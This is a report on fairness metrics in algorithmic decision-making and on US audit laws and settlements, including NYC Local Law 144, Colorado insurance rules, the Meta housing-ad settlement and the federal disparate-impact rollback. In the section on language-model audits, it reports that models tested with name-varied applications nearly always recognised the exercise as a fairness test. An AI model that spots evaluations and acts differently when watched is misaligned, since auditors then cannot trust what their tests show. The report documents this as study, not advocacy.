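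The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.20, but only by making the groups unequal on another metric. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. If the FNR stayed at 0.3, the PPV would rise to 0.78, and the same label would mean a 78% chance of reoffending in one group and a 60% chance in the other.

Only part of the racial disparity in COMPAS's false positive rates was inevitable, although ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the disparity follows inevitably from the test's design. With the COMPAS base rates, equal positive predictive values and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS rated a smaller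 share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants as low risk.

The base rates may also be unreliable because they are based on arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the records overstate the difference between the groups, and this error affects every metric in the table except demographic parity.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about risk scores that does not involve a cutoff. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend is also the same in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

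In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If x is the average score of people who do not reoffend and y is the average score of those who do, then (1 − p)x + py = p. If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges who estimate risks. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of the three conditions over the others.

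### How close to equal is possible

Few auditors need exact equality between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that practitioners often accept differences of a few percentage points, and that many models can then meet the supposedly incompatible metrics together. It supports this with experiments on five real datasets, including some with moderately different base rates. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) describes a way to adjust a finished model's predictions to bring it as close as possible to demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity at once, with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 datasets as evidence that the impossibility theorems often overstate the practical conflict.

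These results are compatible with the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a tool that comes very close to meeting all three conditions must come close to perfect prediction or equal base rates. With a tolerance of five or ten points, a tool can be much further from both than with a tolerance of half a point.

The audit result also depends on whether the auditor compares error rates by their difference or their ratio. Bell and colleagues found that models satisfying the metrics within a tolerance were often easier to find when there were fewer places to fill. Suppose the base rates are 51% and 39% and the PPV is 0.6 in both groups. A tool that misses 30% of the positive cases in each group has false positive rates of 49% and 30%, a gap of 19 points. A tool that flags few people and misses 90% of the positive cases in each group has rates of about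 7% and 4%, a gap of less than three points. The second tool would fall within a five-point tolerance. But the first group's rate is 1.6 times the second's with either tool, so a ratio test like the four-fifths rule would show no improvement.

### Who chooses the metric

Mathematics can show which fairness metrics can be satisfied together, but not which combination to prefer. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Statutes rarely name a metric, though New York City's hiring law does, so the auditor, the vendor or the client paying for the audit usually chooses.

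*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways a developer can misuse fairness metrics. A developer can try several metrics and report the one that makes the system look fair, or keep one metric and try different groups until a comparison comes out well. The second method is a form of p-hacking, in which researchers run many tests and report only the favorable results. The usual statistical corrections for multiple tests protect against the second method but not the first. Northpointe could have reported predictive parity alone, and every number in its report would have been correct. Naming the metric before anyone sees the results prevents this, although a client who knows the product well may still guess which metric it will pass.

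Some researchers consult the people affected when choosing a fairness metric. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, draws on earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and company representatives. The interviews suggested using conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among people with similar qualifications and so still requires someone to decide which qualifications count.

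### Equality that depends on context

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) makes the best-known case against letting developers set fairness metrics and thresholds. It reviews European discrimination cases and finds that courts rarely use statistics. With no fixed threshold, judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, and whether the disparity reflects a wider injustice. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and consider it a deliberate strength of the law. A developer who builds a fixed metric and threshold into software takes those decisions away from the courts. Wachter and colleagues argue that only judges, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make them.

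But they do not want to leave everything to intuition. Victims of a biased algorithm may never notice it, and without standard evidence, developers can pick whichever metric suits them. Judges' own rough tests can also fail. Some European courts have in effect asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people a rule disadvantages. A company with 100 white employees and 10 Black ones could disadvantage all 10 Black employees and still pass such a test by disadvantaging just 10 of the white employees in the same way.

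Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that developers routinely report conditional demographic disparity. Among people who share an attribute, such as a qualification, this measure compares the protected group's share of those rejected with its share of those accepted. A disparity exists if the first share is larger. They intend the measure as evidence for a court to interpret, and it has no pass mark.

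Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, show how an impact ratio can change depending on whether it is calculated overall or by department. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In the published figures for six departments, women had an overall impact ratio of 0.69, yet a higher acceptance rate than men in four of the six. In one department, men's ratio fell below 0.8.

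Breaking the figures down by position can also reveal a disparity. Earlier studies pooled a vendor's data and found little adverse impact. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analyzed 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor's algorithms, and examined each position separately. It found that about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group.

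The proposal's weak point is the choice of R. Weerts and colleagues describe an employer that bases new employees' pay on their previous salaries, which tends to perpetuate the gender pay gap. An auditor who compared only men and women with the same previous salary would find nothing wrong. Like Wachter and colleagues, they conclude that no single metric or threshold can establish legal compliance.

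Supporters of standard metrics can reasonably reply that developers have to test a system before any court sees it, and can't test it against an unknown future judgment. Bell and colleagues agree that the choice of metric and tolerance depends on context and should involve the people affected. Once somebody has made that choice, a developer can check whether a suitable model exists, and an auditor can check whether the developer found it. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers under fairness constraints to see whether they could reduce bias while leaving room for judicial interpretation, but describe their results as preliminary. The two sides partly agree, since Wachter and colleagues also want a standard measurement but object to letting its author decide what counts as a pass.

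### Passing a metric with the wrong goal

A fairness metric can also make a system seem legitimate when the system should have had a different goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) call this "bias laundering" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. Someone makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor certifies that the system meets the target fairly.

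An algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs could have found the algorithm accurate for both groups.

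Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They accept that auditors should not make policy, but argue that choosing a goal is already a policy decision, which an audit should at least make visible. The harm from a badly chosen target is well documented. The risk that an audit could make such a system look fair is plausible, but they offer no case in which an audit cleared a system like the health algorithm.

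### Language models that make decisions

Auditors of language models have not agreed on a metric either. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses demographic parity, which it describes as common in the literature. *FairLens* (2026), which tests models that read images in hiring, legal and healthcare settings, adds a measure of how often a model attaches unsupported labels to people from particular groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) compares how well a model ranks the right biographies above the wrong ones for men and for women.

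*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose model can be fair by these metrics across all its uses. Group metrics need a defined population, a decision and often a correct answer, and a model used both to screen résumés and to draft emails has no single set of these. It recommends evaluating models in specific contexts, as a bias auditor of a hiring tool would already do.

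Even in one context, the way an auditor poses the question can affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied only the names in job applications, credit files and emergency cases to signal race and gender, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They also planted artificial disparities in the rankings to check that the method could detect bias. It reliably detected the larger disparities, but not those as small as the effects in dispute.

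A candidate's place in the list affected rankings at least about as much as race did. Models favored the candidate listed first by about 0.09 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.05, though the difference was not statistically reliable. When the candidates were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them as tied, and when asked, they nearly always identified the exercise as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran advise auditors to use several formats, because a model that passes when it rates applicants one at a time may fail when it ranks them. Their design can't measure error rates, because the applicants were invented and there is no actual job performance to check the models' judgments against.

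## Laws and settlements that tell bias auditors what to measure

Most discrimination law does not specify a metric for auditors to calculate, but some laws and settlements do. Four American examples cover hiring, insurance, housing advertisements and personal loans.

| | What must be measured | Pass mark | Who set the measure | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these | None | A city agency, under a law passed by the City Council | Nothing under this law, though other discrimination laws apply |
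| Colorado's insurance law | Unfair discrimination by race, using tests that the regulator drafted in 2023 | None in force when insurers prepared their December 2024 reports | The state legislature and the insurance regulator | The insurer must remedy the discrimination |
| The Meta settlement | The gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it | A required share of ads must stay within set gaps | The US Justice Department and Meta | Meta answers to a federal court |
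| The Upstart monitorship | Stand-ins for race, gaps in approvals and prices, and alternative models | None | The lender, two advocacy groups and an outside monitor | The monitor publishes a recommendation, which the lender can refuse |

### New York City's formula

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and left the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to define the required calculations. The department published a draft rule, revised it twice after public comments, and adopted the final version in April 2023. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) reports that an earlier study of those comments found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool and the law's omission of age, disability and pregnancy. An audit that measured only what the rule requires would produce no evidence on the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

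The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires impact ratios for two sex categories, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two, or 23 ratios in all.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares groups by scoring rate, the share of each group's members who score above the median of the whole sample. This can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

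One of the rule's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have an impact ratio of 0.82, but Asian women have a scoring rate of 25%, compared with 75% for Hispanic men, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that Local Law 144 would not require the employer to stop using the tool. The department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

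The rules on data are also loose. An employer may rely on an audit of pooled data from many employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, and the pooled data need not come from similar jobs. Bommasani and colleagues, who found adverse impact by examining each position separately, point out that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for a single position. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the department requires only an explanation of where it came from. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), add that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

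### What employers published

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each search. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

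Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is hiding one, has decided the law does not apply, or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

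An employer that has an audit may prefer not to post it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also believed that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8. Employers withholding unfavorable audits would explain the difference, although the data cannot prove that this happened.

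Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and the earlier nine in 386 arises because the new figure counts audits and the earlier one counts ratios. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Both observed figures exclude tools whose audits were not published.

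The audits also show that a simple formula can leave auditors a lot of discretion. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left out some groups when choosing the comparison group. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. One auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, and another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

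Missing data is a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants were the majority. Suppose 100 applicants identify themselves as Black, the tool selects 40 of them, and the most selected group has a rate of 50%. The impact ratio is 0.8. Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their race, but all of them were Black. If the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 20% and the ratio 0.4. If it selected them all, the rate would be 70%, which is 1.4 times the other group's.

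Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for each group and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the Comptroller's December 2025 report. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller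 found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, sells audits under this law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. They also report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the extent of non-compliance is hard to know if, as Wright and colleagues argue, outsiders cannot distinguish violators from employers the law does not cover.

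The department has since gained money, staff and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It names algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions among the department's priorities.

### Colorado's insurance rules

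New York specified a calculation and attached no consequence to the result. Colorado specified the consequence before it had settled on the calculation.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) addresses insurers' use of outside consumer data, and algorithms that rely on it, in pricing, underwriting and claims. The law treats a model as unfairly discriminatory if its results are disproportionately negative for a protected group and the disparity is greater than the insurance risk reasonably explains. It sets no numerical limit on the disparity. Like the business necessity test, it accepts some unequal outcomes and requires a judgment about how much disparity the insurer can justify.

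The state's Division of Insurance addresses governance and testing in separate regulations. Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) reports that the division adopted the governance rule on September 21, 2023, and published a draft testing rule six days later. A later version of the governance rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), requires insurers to have systems for determining whether their data and models may discriminate by race. Insurers must also remedy any unfair discrimination that the division's quantitative tests detect. This duty covers only race, although the statute also protects many other characteristics, including sex, religion and disability.

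The tests were to come from the other regulation, the *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which covers life insurers. An insurer would first estimate applicants' race and ethnicity, then test whether approval decisions differed between groups, then whether premiums did, and finally test individual variables in its models. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) gives October 26, 2023 as the deadline for public comment.

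More than a year later, the division still had not adopted the testing rules. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* says that life insurers therefore asked what to write about their testing in the annual reports due on December 1, 2024. Any cutoff in the 2023 draft was still a proposal, so an auditor who applied it would have been choosing that criterion without a rule requiring it.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

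Insurers generally do not ask applicants about their race, so the Colorado draft would have them infer it from names and addresses. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of each group live.

Suppose 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with that name lives in a neighborhood that is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4 divided by the sum of the two, 3.0, or 80%.

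The estimate may be wrong for any one person. Across thousands of people, random errors tend to mix the groups together and make a disparity look smaller. Errors can also exaggerate a disparity, for instance if the Black applicants whom the method misclassifies as white mostly have higher incomes.

New York City forbids auditors of hiring tools to use inferred demographic data. This keeps inference errors out of the audits, but auditors can do little about applicants who leave the demographic questions blank. Colorado's draft rule for insurers, if it became final, would require the kind of inference that New York City prohibits.

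### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

In June 2022, the US Justice Department settled a housing discrimination case against Meta, which owns Facebook. Advertisers on Meta's platforms choose an audience, and Meta's algorithms then select which members of that audience see the ad. The department alleged that these algorithms skewed the delivery of housing ads by sex and race. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It also had to build a system to reduce the skew and agree with the department on numerical targets, which it did in January 2023.

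The targets concern what the settlement calls variance, the gap between the eligible audience for an ad and the people who actually saw it. Meta calculates this gap with a measure called earth mover's distance: the smallest share of one audience that would have to change groups to match the other. If a move between any two groups counts the same, the variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares:

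variance = ½ × (|e₁ − a₁| + |e₂ − a₂| + …)

where e is a group's share of the eligible audience and a is its share of the actual audience.

Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Hispanic, 12% Black and 8% Asian, and its actual audience is 66% white, 21% Hispanic, 5% Black and 8% Asian. The differences are 6, 1, 7 and 0 points, so the variance is 7%.

The standard applies to housing ads as a group, so an individual ad can exceed the variance limits. For estimated race and ethnicity, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for roughly 80% of ads and at or below 5% for roughly 57%. In one reporting period, Meta narrowly met both targets, with 81.3% and 58.8%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm acting as outside reviewer, obtained the same figures. The Justice Department required Meta to meet the targets in stages and expected the new system to reduce the variances substantially.

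These numbers are exact but not obviously strict. In the example above, the ad falls within the 10% limit even though the Black share of its audience dropped from 12% to 5%. Black users were about 0.38 times as likely as white users to see the ad, an impact ratio less than half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A group that made up 8% of the eligible audience could disappear from the actual audience without pushing the variance above 10%. The variance is also measured against the eligible audience, so an ad aimed at an almost entirely white audience could have a variance of zero. The settlement partly addresses this by barring housing advertisers from using targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics.

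Guidehouse verified the results by checking how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated race with BISG, added up the times people saw each ad, and calculated the variance and the share of ads within each limit. Meta counted a person as belonging to a group if the estimated probability reached 50%. In its first review, Guidehouse independently recalculated the variance for each housing ad. It also tested how far the results depended on the threshold and on the random noise that Meta adds to protect users' privacy.

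Guidehouse could not trace every step on real users because the detailed records for the reporting period were unavailable, so it built a synthetic dataset representing ten days of ad delivery to supplement its analysis. A later Guidehouse report again found Meta's figures above the required levels. Guidehouse did not have to decide whether those levels were adequate, since the two parties had already agreed on them.

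According to the National Association of Realtors, court oversight and regular reviews under the agreement were to run until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties or the court extended them, Meta no longer has to meet the targets, which never applied to other advertising platforms.

### Upstart and the price of accuracy

Upstart is a financial technology company that uses AI to assess loan applicants. It agreed with two advocacy groups, the Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to several years of monitoring by Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm.

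Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) reports that the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any variable in Upstart's model acted as a close proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. It also found no disparities in the prices borrowers paid. But the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, so the monitor proposed a less discriminatory alternative. Upstart rejected that proposal but adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations.

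The disagreement was over how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. When an analyst compares many versions of a lending model, some will have a smaller disparity but predict default slightly less accurately.

Suppose a lender's current model approves 10,000 borrowers, of whom 500 default. An alternative also approves 10,000, of whom 510 default, and raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.78 to 0.86. If each borrower has a 5% chance of default, the number of defaults would typically vary by about 22 through chance, so the lender could not distinguish the two models using one year's results. A monitor could reasonably call them equally accurate. The lender could reply that ten extra defaults are still an expected cost, even if a test cannot detect them, and that the costs of repeated concessions would add up.

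US employment law leaves this question open by using two competing phrases, "substantially equally valid" and "just as well". A court could have answered it for Upstart, but nobody had sued the company. The monitor could publish its view, but the company did not have to follow it.

### How fixed the yardstick is

New York comes closest to giving bias auditors the fixed, external standard that the law is supposed to provide. Its formula is public, but more than half of the published audits contained ratios that the formula rules out. Even an auditor who follows the formula perfectly has no basis in Local Law 144 for saying that a tool passed or failed, though some have said so anyway. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" its own standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor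 had failed a tool.

The audited company and the Justice Department negotiated the only firm pass mark among the four. The audit was still meaningful because the department could refuse to sign, an outside firm recalculated the results, and a federal court had authority over the agreement. A company can therefore help write a criterion and still face a demanding check, provided that someone else has to accept the criterion and can enforce it. The drawback in this case was that the standard bound only one company for a few years.

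## How discrimination standards change

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the US government removed disparate impact from several of its civil rights regulations, although Congress had not changed the statutes behind them. An auditor who tests a lending model now works under a different federal rule from the one in force in June 2026. Federal agencies cannot rewrite the parts of the doctrine that rest on statutes, court decisions or state laws.

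### An order to stop enforcing

The changes began with *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which President Trump issued on April 23 of that year as Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A president can't amend a statute by executive order, so Trump relied on his authority over federal agencies. Agencies had to "deprioritize" enforcement of every law that includes disparate-impact liability, and the order lists the section of Title VII that contains the disparate-impact test. They also had to review pending cases and existing court judgments based on the doctrine. The attorney general had to start repealing disparate-impact regulations and look for grounds to challenge similar state laws.

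None of this changed the wording of Title VII. Rejected job applicants could still sue under it, but they could no longer expect the government's help. The EEOC had supported Derek Mobley against Workday in 2024, and the order required it to reconsider any such position.

### Programs that receive federal money

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal funds. The statute does not mention unequal effects. The Justice Department's regulations covered them from 1966 until December 10, 2025, when the department deleted those provisions with immediate effect (Department of Justice, 2025).

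The department had a strong legal argument. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private plaintiffs cannot enforce the regulations on unequal effects. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. In 2024, it ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The department concluded that Title VI has a single best meaning and that its regulations had gone beyond it.

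The department considered keeping a narrower version of the rule for some education or housing cases but decided that any version would have the same legal flaw. It accepted that the repeal might leave some problems unaddressed. Funding recipients should still keep racial data, and the department and private plaintiffs can still use disparities as evidence of intent.

Private plaintiffs already could not enforce these regulations, so after the repeal nobody could. The Transportation Department followed with its own repeal in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

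### The lending rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, had included an "effects test" modeled on Griggs. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removed the test, effective July 21. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also states that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability.

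The new wording still prohibits a lender from using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected characteristic if someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. A lender that scored applicants by neighborhood in order to exclude Black borrowers would violate the rule, but a lender whose software found the same pattern without anyone intending it would not.

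Four organizations sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded ECOA in 1976, because a Senate report cites the case. It adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB based its decision on the act's text and saw no need to weigh its purpose.

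The plaintiffs' main difficulty is the text of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic but has no phrase equivalent to those the Supreme Court has read as covering effects in two other statutes. Title VII forbids practices that "adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making housing "unavailable". The plaintiffs reply that the Court used the words "on the basis of" in Griggs to describe barriers that discriminate in effect. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

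### Housing

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has changed its position on disparate impact several times. It adopted a regulation in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with one that made claims harder to win, and restored the earlier test in 2023. In January 2026, it proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). This was still a proposal in late April, when *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described its likely effects.

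Even a final rule could not abolish disparate impact claims about housing, because the Supreme Court interpreted the Fair Housing Act to allow them in Inclusive Communities. The rule would remove HUD's account of who has to prove what, leaving courts to settle that case by case. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) disputed, in a comment letter on the proposal, that HUD was merely deferring to the courts. HUD had already announced that it would not enforce the Act in disparate impact cases.

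### What agencies cannot remove

The same federal policy has therefore had very different results, depending on the source of each test.

| Area | Source of the disparate impact test | Federal action | Who can still bring a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | The statute, since 1991 | Agencies must deprioritize enforcement | Job applicants and employees |
| Housing (Fair Housing Act) | The Supreme Court's reading of the statute | HUD proposed to remove its regulations | Tenants, buyers and mortgage applicants |
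| Lending (ECOA) | A regulation from 1977; the Supreme Court has not decided whether the statute supports it | The CFPB removed the test | Borrowers, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Federally funded programs (Title VI) | Regulations only | Three departments repealed theirs | Nobody, under the repealed regulations |

Only Congress can amend Title VII to remove the disparate-impact test, but the Supreme Court could hold the test unconstitutional, as the Office of Legal Counsel wants. A later administration could restore the lending test through the same procedure that removed it, unless courts have ruled by then that ECOA does not allow it.

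### New Jersey and Colorado

States have their own discrimination laws. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on December 15, 2025, five days after the Justice Department repealed its own. The rule covers employment, housing, home lending, public accommodations and contracting, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. On September 3, 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarizes the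 complaint, which describes the rule as much tougher than federal law:

- A challenger can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants.
- The gap does not have to be large or statistically significant.
- In housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

The last point resembles European law more than Title VII. The association argues that the rule violates equal protection and that federal law overrides it. No judge had ruled on either claim when the case began.

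Colorado retreated from a broader law, its AI Act of 2024, which is separate from its insurance law. The act would have required developers and users of AI in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. In December 2025, Trump criticized the act by name in another executive order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

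The AI developer xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated equal protection. In May, before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that drops the duty of care and focuses on telling people about automated decisions. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027. Federal opposition only partly explains the change, because the governor had expressed doubts when he signed the original act and the legislature had delayed it before the December order. Colorado's general discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI.

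### One mortgage model, two audits

Suppose a New Jersey lender uses a model that approves 800 of 1,000 white mortgage applicants (80%) and 120 of 200 Black applicants (60%). The impact ratio is 0.75, and the gap is about six standard deviations. The developer has also built a second model that predicts default equally well and approves the same share of white applicants but 68% of Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.85. The lender knows about the second model but keeps the first because it is already installed.

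An auditor examines the first model in June 2026 and again in August. Nothing about the model, the applicants or the lender's reasons has changed.

| Standard | What the auditor looks for in June | What the auditor looks for in August |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Unequal effects, a business justification and less discriminatory alternatives | Intent, including the deliberate use of proxies |
| Fair Housing Act | Unequal effects, a business justification and less discriminatory alternatives | The same |
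| New Jersey's rule | Unequal effects, with the lender responsible for ruling out alternatives | The same |

In June, the auditor should report a likely violation of Regulation B because an equally accurate alternative with a smaller disparity was available. In August, the same statistics are not enough, and the auditor has to search emails, design documents and the choice of variables for signs that somebody wanted to disadvantage Black applicants. The model now passes because reluctance to replace installed software is not such a sign.

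The model still has a problem under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and an auditor who checked only the revised lending rule would miss it. If the product were an unsecured personal loan unrelated to housing, the Fair Housing Act would not apply, and no federal regulation would require the auditor to look for unequal effects. A borrower could still sue under ECOA and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading. However, ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so the lender might not be liable for loans it refused before the ruling.

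New Jersey's rule gives the same result in both months, and the lender would struggle to prove that no alternative existed when its own developer had built one. The rule matters even more for small lenders, if the association describes it correctly. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 white applicants and 12 of 20 Black applicants. The impact ratio is again 0.75, but the gap is about 1.9 standard deviations, just short of the usual level of statistical significance. The lender could argue in federal court that its figures prove nothing, but it might still have to justify the model in New Jersey.

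### Quotas and hidden motives

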